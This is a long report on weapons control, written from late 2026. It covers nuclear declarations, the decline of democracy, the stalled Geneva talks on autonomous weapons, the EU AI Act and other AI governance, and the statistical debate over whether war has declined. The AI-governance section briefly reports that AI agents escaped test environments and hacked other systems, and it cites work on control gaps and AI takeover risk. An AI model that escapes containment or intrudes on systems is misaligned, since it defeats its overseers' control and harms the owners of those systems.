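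On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a short four-point declaration. In it they repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration sets no date and does not mention cutting weapons. Trump had wanted to discuss arms control but realised it was a difficult topic for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”*. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was unambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

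The Arms Control Association notes that in 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had gone further and named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The declaration also warned the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the war in Ukraine, not to abuse its jurisdiction. It stressed the immunity of state officials, although two of the three governments had helped to try German leaders at Nuremberg.

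### The treaties that have lasted

Most members of the older and broader treaties have stayed in them. SIPRI lists 35 arms control and disarmament agreements in force on 1 January 2026, although this includes the treaty on European armies and New START, which was due to expire five weeks later. Two more countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, bringing its membership to 190. More than 160 countries remain in the Mine Ban Treaty. SIPRI also found no serious attempt to dismantle the international arrangements for controlling arms exports, which suggests that many governments still value them.

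The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force whether or not its members agree on a review document. Kommersant's *Обзор, да и только* reports that Russia's foreign ministry made this point after the May conference and called the treaty a cornerstone of international security. North Korea, which left in 2003, was still the only member to have withdrawn when the conference ended. In AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that rhetorical support was strong but that the foundations were "cracking".

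Kimball's worry seems justified, because a government can stay in a treaty and do less of what it requires. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is slowly gaining members, but they submitted 68 per cent of the required annual reports for 2024, down from 77 per cent for 2019. Iran was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026, but had not let inspectors into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025. Numerical limits on weapons that great powers want have fared worst, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which most armies have little use for, have fared better.

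### How V-Dem measures democracy

Restraints inside states have weakened over the same period. The most detailed measure comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, who have scored over 600 attributes of 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Several experts, usually at least five for recent years, answer each question about a country, such as how likely its legislature would be to investigate the executive if the executive broke the law. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, partly by comparing how they score the same imaginary countries.

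V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part, E, covers voting rights, fair elections, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal part, L, covers equality before the law and how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive. The index equals 0.25F + 0.25L + 0.5FL, where F is E raised to the power 1.585, which lowers the scores of countries with middling elections. A country with E at 0.8 and L at 0.9 scores 0.72. If L drops to 0.5 and E stays the same, the score falls to 0.48.

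In 1900 only a handful of countries were democracies by modern standards, and women could vote in national elections only in New Zealand. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who used a looser definition, counted 29 democracies in the early 1920s, 12 in 1942, 36 in the early 1960s and 30 in the mid-1970s. The largest increase followed, as dictatorships fell in southern Europe, Latin America and the Soviet bloc. V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. According to beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's figures show that the average person has no more democracy than in 1978 and that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies. Delgado's *Informe V-Dem 2026* reports that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, against 12 in 2005.

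The share of the world's people living in autocracies depends heavily on how India is classified, because it has more than a sixth of the world's population. V-Dem counts it as an autocracy. If it counted as a democracy, the share would be about 56 per cent. More broadly, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that need no expert judgement, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy in the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern leaders weaken courts and the press without cancelling elections, so simple counts miss the damage. Some right-wing critics also object to the project's funding from George Soros's foundation, one of its many donors.

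A second index, in International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), shows stagnation overall, with declines in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures and access to justice. It relies partly on V-Dem's data, so the two indexes are not independent. It seems fairly clear that democracy has declined since about 2010, but much less clear by how much.

### What the decline means for control of armed force

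The largest recent change is in the United States, which has the world's most powerful armed forces. Its V-Dem democracy score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, and it went from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the San Francisco Bay Times' *Democracy Under Trump Administration Is Deteriorating at Unprecedented Rate, New Report Finds*. None of the fall came from elections, which V-Dem scores only in national election years, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. The causes included weaker courts, less freedom of expression and a steep drop in legislative constraints on the president. V-Dem's researchers attribute that drop to a Republican Congress, according to *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026).

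V-Dem's questions about legislatures cover whether they question and investigate the executive, but not whether they control war. American presidents had been going to war without congressional authorisation since Korea, long before the decline. A falling score is therefore probably better evidence of a president's freedom to use soldiers at home, the danger that the English Bill of Rights addressed.

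In the United States, the courts have still had some effect. In 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops, part-time soldiers whom state governors normally command, into several cities over the objections of local leaders. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy them in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued, and days later he announced that he was withdrawing them from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

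## Autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, 2013–2026

While governments were abandoning older arms treaties, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on a new one for autonomous weapons. Once a person switches on such a weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any radar that starts transmitting. AI lets a machine recognise a wider range of targets, such as a truck parked under trees or a person carrying a rifle.

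### Thirteen years of talks

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2013 its members agreed to discuss the subject for four days the following May. Two more such meetings followed, and then a formal group of government experts met for 62 days between 2017 and 2023, according to a list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The experts agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, but those laws already forbade this.

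The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. At their conference in December 2021, most wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it. The conference instead instructed the convention's group of experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

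In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) responded by asking their experts to work until 2026 on the "elements" of a possible instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* suggests that the military powers may have wanted a long timetable to keep the subject in Geneva and away from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto and where 164 states had backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons that November.

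The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. *The Washington Post* reported that the American and Russian delegations, each with about ten lawyers, had spent about 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the story, *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, they removed the requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that a person check certain targets picked by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that references to ethics and to how manufacturers design the weapons were also removed. The final text still affirmed that obeying international law takes human judgement and control. Seventy-six states wanted to negotiate a treaty, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

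### The conference of November 2026

The members met again in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he describes a series of concessions by the majority.

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
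| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

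The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final wording, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The members had also used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, so the change after five years of work was from "possible measures" to "an instrument".

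Russia led the opposition. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everybody could accept but would not commit to a binding treaty. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. The same report lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European states as open to a new protocol, so the positions of Britain, France and Germany are unclear. China, Iran and Ukraine were also open to a new protocol.

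The obstacle in 2026 was that a few powerful governments did not want to be bound, and the consensus rule let them hold up everyone else. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, instead blamed the pace of diplomacy, saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). But diplomats can work quickly when the countries at the table want the same thing, as they did on the Mine Ban Treaty once its supporters had left this same convention.

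The majority could still try other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a protocol, and if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The General Assembly could also start negotiations, and in October, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations. Either route would probably produce a treaty that the United States and Russia do not join, like the Mine Ban Treaty.

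The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers a different precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which members of the convention adopted before any army had used the lasers widely, though armies had little need for a weapon that blinded soldiers. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks that the more able governments have been to deploy autonomous weapons, the less willing they have been to accept even non-binding commitments on them. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he also notes that many governments quietly tolerate Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

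### Autonomous weapons in use

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of these drones have human pilots. Jamming can cut the radio link, so both sides have added software that lets a drone fly the last stretch by itself towards a target the pilot has already picked. The news site RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of steering each one. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect people to keep deciding what to strike.

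Activists say that drones that choose their own targets have already attacked in some places, though nobody has deployed them widely. Such cases are hard to confirm because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person approved the attack. In 2021, UN investigators reported that a Turkish-made drone capable of attacking on its own had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. They did not establish that it was choosing its own targets at the time or that it had killed anyone.

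AI that recommends targets for people to approve is already in wide use. According to *The Washington Post*, the US military used Anthropic's AI to help find and strike nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many officers presumably shared the work, so each may have had longer per target, but human approval at that rate could become a formality. The clause on checking targets, which the American and Russian delegations deleted in September, addressed this problem.

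The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), in June 2026 Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September.

Officials do not always apply the rules they already have. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, published in October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those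 principles had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects were a small sample from more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Nine days earlier, by contrast, the diplomats in Geneva had given themselves until 2028.

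Anthropic, a private company, also tried to impose a limit by asking for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable can be compared with what AI systems could do at each stage.

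| Date | The law | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, writes fluent paragraphs but often gets simple sums wrong |
| November 2022 | Governments and the European Parliament are still debating it | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which answers questions and writes essays and short programs, but often invents facts |
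| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI's GPT-4o fixes about a third of 500 real software bugs in a test |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | AI agents finish some software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by what people used it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed duties on others, such as screening job applicants, but it did not address general-purpose models. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, lawmakers added a chapter on these models, and they adopted the Act about 18 months later, in June 2024. Makers of the most powerful models must test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict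 their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It took 18 months to write rules for models like ChatGPT's and nearly four years before they could be enforced. Meanwhile the systems had changed a great deal. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had missed the weakness in two years of review.

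There is no evidence yet that the Act can change what a major company does. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act also excludes military systems, so it does not cover the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

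### Britain and the United States

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law. The compact has no text yet, and an earlier British initiative lost momentum. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, after which several countries set up safety institutes. Within two years, Chesterman recounts, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

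The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips. After the release of Mythos Preview raised fears about cyberattacks, the Trump administration arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, in a voluntary scheme with classified tests. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but Congress has not passed it. California and New York have their own laws on the most advanced models, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

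### Whether AI outpaces institutions

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that AI research effort is growing hundreds of times as fast as human research effort. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, the total would start growing at roughly AI's rate. They illustrate this by imagining the events of the past century squeezed into a decade. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, but leaders would need as much sleep as before.

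By Ian Morris's scores, Western war-making capacity grew fiftyfold in the twentieth century. Lawmakers took a little over five years to bring the AI Act from proposal to enforcement. At the twentieth century's pace, capacity would grow by about 23 per cent in that time. If fiftyfold growth took only a decade, capacity would increase nearly eightfold over the same period.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar forecast for medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he suggests that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten. He expects constraints such as experiments that take a fixed time, missing data and human laws to prevent instant change. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, so it is too early to check the forecast. Mathematics is a partial test, because a proof needs thought and hardly any equipment. In 2026, AI systems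 settled several famous problems that had been open for decades. That supports the claim that AI can speed up research, but making a weapon also takes factories and testing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from diffusion, the slow process in which people and organisations learn to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the diffusion of AI to take decades too, which would give courts, regulators and companies time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands. Armies were about as slow to master new weapons, according to the HERO study.

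The history of the AI Act partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. European lawmakers adapted their proposal to a technology they had not foreseen, and no disaster happened in the meantime. Hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT within three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this overstates how fast the technology spread, because people used such tools for only a small share of their working hours.

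Their argument is weakest for weapons, and they explicitly exclude military AI. Drones became the main cause of Russian casualties within about four years of the 2022 invasion, much faster than the lag HERO measured, although human pilots flew most of those drones. Slow diffusion also offers little protection when a single user can do great harm. The first two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people, although such bombs never spread through the economy. One researcher with an AI model broke a cryptographic scheme in 60 hours, even if ordinary offices were adopting AI slowly.

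*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the gap between AI and the institutions that control it as AI's capabilities minus the capacity to control them. The paper notes that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that existing safeguards may have enough margin even as the gap widens, so a growing gap would not by itself prove that control had failed. In Geneva, however, the problem does not depend on how fast AI improves, since governments have had 13 years and majority support for a rule on autonomous weapons but still have not adopted one.

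### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Besides looking for treaties and institutions to copy, scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use old proposals to show that drastic ideas once had serious support. They usually cite the Baruch Plan as a mistake, because an arrangement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that because Soviet spies obtained secrets from even the wartime bomb project, a company or country that leads in AI cannot count on staying ahead long enough to make its systems safe.

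Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI in their proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, so none would try. This would work only if each power could see what the others were building.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb. Software is also easy to copy, while a bomb needs rare material and large plants. AI changes faster, so a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finished it, and the world has had no shared shock from AI like Hiroshima. According to Hatz, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the nuclear inspection agency, stress these differences and the limits of the model.

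Verification is the hardest part of nuclear arms control to apply to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but inspectors could quickly tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without opening anything. No comparable test yet exists to determine whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, think formal limits may be premature. They suggest that governments start by sharing more information about their military AI, as the superpowers did about their own forces in the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidents.

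Advanced chips may be the nearest equivalent to uranium. They are physical, and only a few companies can make them, so governments could track who has them. But chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect. Nuclear weapons also have no parallel to leaked model weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run. The researcher Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful than most, argues that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

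Tracking chips would help with the largest models, which need big data centres, but much less with the weapons discussed in Geneva. A drone can run on a cheap chip, and a software update could let a piloted drone choose its own targets the day after an inspection. An inspector who read the code would also learn how to defeat the drone, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The interwar rules on submarines and bombers are closer precedents for autonomous weapons, because most of the text agreed in September would likewise limit how armed forces use the weapons without banning them.

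## The dispute over whether war has declined, 2011–2026

If governance institutions contained destructive capacity, people should be no more likely to die in a war than when weapons were much weaker, and perhaps less likely. Scholars have argued since 2011 about whether this is true. They mostly use similar lists of wars, but disagree about what to infer from a list in which one war killed more people than dozens of others combined.

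### Steven Pinker's measure

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of almost every kind, from wars and genocides to the spanking of children, has declined over the long run. He relied partly on the fall in European homicide since the Middle Ages. In a talk that October, quoted in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*, he acknowledged that the decline had not been steady and might not continue. He listed five causes: the state's monopoly of force, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and the spread of reason.

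Pinker counted violent deaths relative to population, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Violence Declining?* explains. This measures the risk that a person alive at the time would die violently, and it greatly changes how wars rank. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the risk specialists Cirillo and Taleb put the dead of the Second World War at 73 million, or 3.2 per cent of the people then living. Their middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion, which devastated China from 755 to 763, is 13 million, or 5.4 per cent. Pinker used 36 million for the rebellion and ranked it as the worst atrocity in history, with the Second World War ninth.

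The Chinese figures come from tax censuses, which counted far fewer people after the rebellion than before it. Cirillo and Taleb note that the rebellion may also have removed many of the census-takers, and that the real toll could be ten times lower than 13 million. If so, the rebellion killed about 0.5 per cent of the world's people, a much smaller share than the Second World War did.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), objects to dividing war deaths by world population. He says this assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally more violent. The world's population has also grown so fast in the past 200 years that almost any series of wars will appear to decline when counted this way. Pinker's measure is the right one for estimating a person's risk of dying in a war. It is weaker evidence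 that institutions have improved, because it would show progress even if governments kept fighting wars as often and as large as before.

Pinker also used the frequency of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 to calculate how likely it was that the next 65 years would see only one such war, the marginal case of Korea. He got one in a thousand, according to the passage quoted in *I'm interviewing Bear Braumoeller about Only the Dead*. But the result depends on which wars count. By a stricter count, great powers have fought about two wars a century, which implies a 2 per cent chance of one each year. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945 is about one in five.

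### Why a few wars dominate the totals

Most of the replies to Pinker rest on an observation from the 1940s by the English mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are rare but so large that they dominate the total. Human heights have no such tail, since nobody is even twice as tall as the average person.

Clauset imagines that Americans' heights are distributed like war sizes, with the average still 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that people were getting shorter, until a giant sharply raised the average.

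Under Richardson's formula, the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −α. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars between states since 1823. The probability that a war kills *at least* *x* people is then proportional to *x* to the power −0.53, so each tenfold increase in *x* multiplies that probability by about 0.3. Of the wars that pass 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 per cent would pass 100,000, 9 per cent a million, and 2.6 per cent ten million.

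Larger wars are rarer, but on average the wars that kill between one and ten million soldiers kill about three times as many in total as those that kill between 100,000 and one million. Clauset, Walter and colleagues report in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) that the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, whereas the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The 38 interstate wars in their data set since 1946 killed about 3.5 million soldiers altogether, roughly a fifth of the Second World War's total. We should therefore expect a few quiet decades after a giant war, whether or not the risk has changed.

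In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker pointed out that he had already devoted 21 pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* to how historians read too much into trends and a dozen more to the thick tail of war sizes. He and his critics disagree about whether the calm since 1945 is long and deep enough to show a real change.

### Cirillo and Taleb's two thousand years

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The largest wars are so extreme that a curve fitted directly to the death tolls has an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. So they rescaled the death tolls to turn the upper limit, the world's population of 7.2 billion in 2015, into infinity. They then fitted a standard formula for extreme events to the rescaled numbers and converted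 the result back.

For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the average death toll in the historical record is about 18 million on the same scale. They estimate that the true average is about 37 million, because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that could have happened. Randomly leaving out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts hardly changed the tail of the distribution, so errors about particular ancient wars have a limited effect on it.

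Cirillo and Taleb also measured the time between large wars. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied very widely. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52 per cent. But the 93-year average probably overstates the normal gap in modern times, because it covers two thousand years, for most of which the world had only a few hundred million people and historians missed many wars. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, which Cirillo and Taleb wrote for a Nobel symposium, calls the theory of a long peace statistically invalid. Their technical paper supports a milder conclusion, which it also states, that the data are neither for nor against a lasting change.

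### Clauset's simulated histories

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) ran a stricter test of the calm since 1945 on the Correlates of War project's list of wars between states, the standard list in political science. It has 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

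| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were about half as frequent after 1940 as before. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk of a large war never changed. He kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as 1940–2003. About 11 per cent contained one as violent as 1914–1939, so even the era of the world wars was not wildly unusual.

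If the risk is constant, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent in any century. Clauset estimates that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. Even if no large war had happened after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

Clauset's result partly reflects the small sample of 95 wars. He assumed that nothing had changed and found the evidence too weak to reject that assumption, but it would also have been too weak to detect a moderate improvement. If governments had halved the frequency of large wars in 1945, there would still be too little data to confirm it. Clauset accepts this and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic.

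### Braumoeller on how small wars grow

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, examined whether war had declined in terms of how often states start conflicts, how deadly their wars are, and how easily a small war becomes a huge one. He measured the frequency of conflict relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, since a world with more countries has more possible wars. According to the book, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the usual rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding the two world wars, and then fell by more than half.

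Braumoeller found no lasting fall in how deadly wars are. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that a conflict that has already passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to those fighting it as the Gulf War against Iraq, and about a 2 per cent chance of matching the First World War. Assuming 50 wars a century, he put the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of the world's population, which would mean at least 70 million dead, at about 13 per cent per century.

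His explanation is that leaders hate to lose, so they take a series of steps that each look reasonable but together end in a catastrophe nobody intended. Clauset, Walter and colleagues later studied escalation using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the next year as it was to shrink by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states did not. They had usable data on only 18 wars between states, though, so the difference is uncertain.

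Braumoeller did find that one kind of institution, the international order, keeps the peace fairly well among its members but makes war with outsiders more likely. An example is the group of liberal democracies that formed around the United States after 1945. Clauset similarly suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have offset the peace among European powers in the worldwide figures.

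The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), praised Braumoeller's statistics and thought the Correlates of War list misses several conflicts after 1945, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. But he was more hopeful than Braumoeller about the future. He noted that no war between states had begun since 2003, with the arguable exception of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and that the world had not gone 17 years without a new one since before Napoleon. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

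### The case for a break around 1950

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same 95 wars and reached a different conclusion. Clauset's model of the heavy tail covers only the 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, whereas this paper modelled all 95 and searched for the date that best divided them into two groups with different sizes. The likeliest date was 1950, with smaller wars afterwards.

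Nils Lid Hjort had published an earlier version on a University of Oslo website after debating Clauset in January 2018. He found that the median war killed about 11,800 soldiers before 1945 and about 5,300 afterwards. Among the 51 larger wars, the best dividing line was February 1965, early in the American war in Vietnam. Clauset's exponent was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after.

That difference greatly changes the expected share of very large wars. With an exponent of 1.45, about 4.4 per cent of wars that pass 7,000 battle deaths go on to pass seven million, compared with about 0.17 per cent with an exponent of 1.93. If Hjort is right, the risk of a world war has fallen by a factor of more than twenty.

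Hjort calculated that a gap this big would arise by chance only 7 times in 1,000. But he chose 1965 because it gave the biggest gap, and a search through many dates will nearly always find one that looks significant. He reported that a general test, which did not pick a date in advance, was not strong enough to reject a constant risk. The later group has only 14 wars, and even if the exponent had stayed at Clauset's estimate, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that none of them passed seven million deaths.

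In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), mathematicians at the University of York used a method that can find several breaks in the data at once. They found one around the Second World War. After dividing the deaths by world population, they found two more, in 1883 and 1994, but with less confidence. The title of the university's press release, *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), overstated how conclusive these findings were.

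Wars between states have probably become somewhat smaller since the middle of the twentieth century, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. It would be surprising even if war sizes had only stayed the same, though this point gets less attention. Between 1800 and 2000, Western war-making capacity grew about 500-fold by Ian Morris's scores, and the world's population grew about sixfold. War sizes did not grow with them, even according to Clauset, who calls their stability "a profound mystery".

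This counts as containment only if rules were the cause, and the statistics cannot show whether the cause was rules, deterrence, soldiers spreading out on the battlefield, or luck. They are also weak evidence about nuclear war, because nobody has used nuclear weapons in any war since 1945. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset extrapolated his model to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of 1,339 years, with a range from under 400 to about 11,000. But most of the wars behind that estimate were fought when no army could have killed a billion people.

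### The count for 2025

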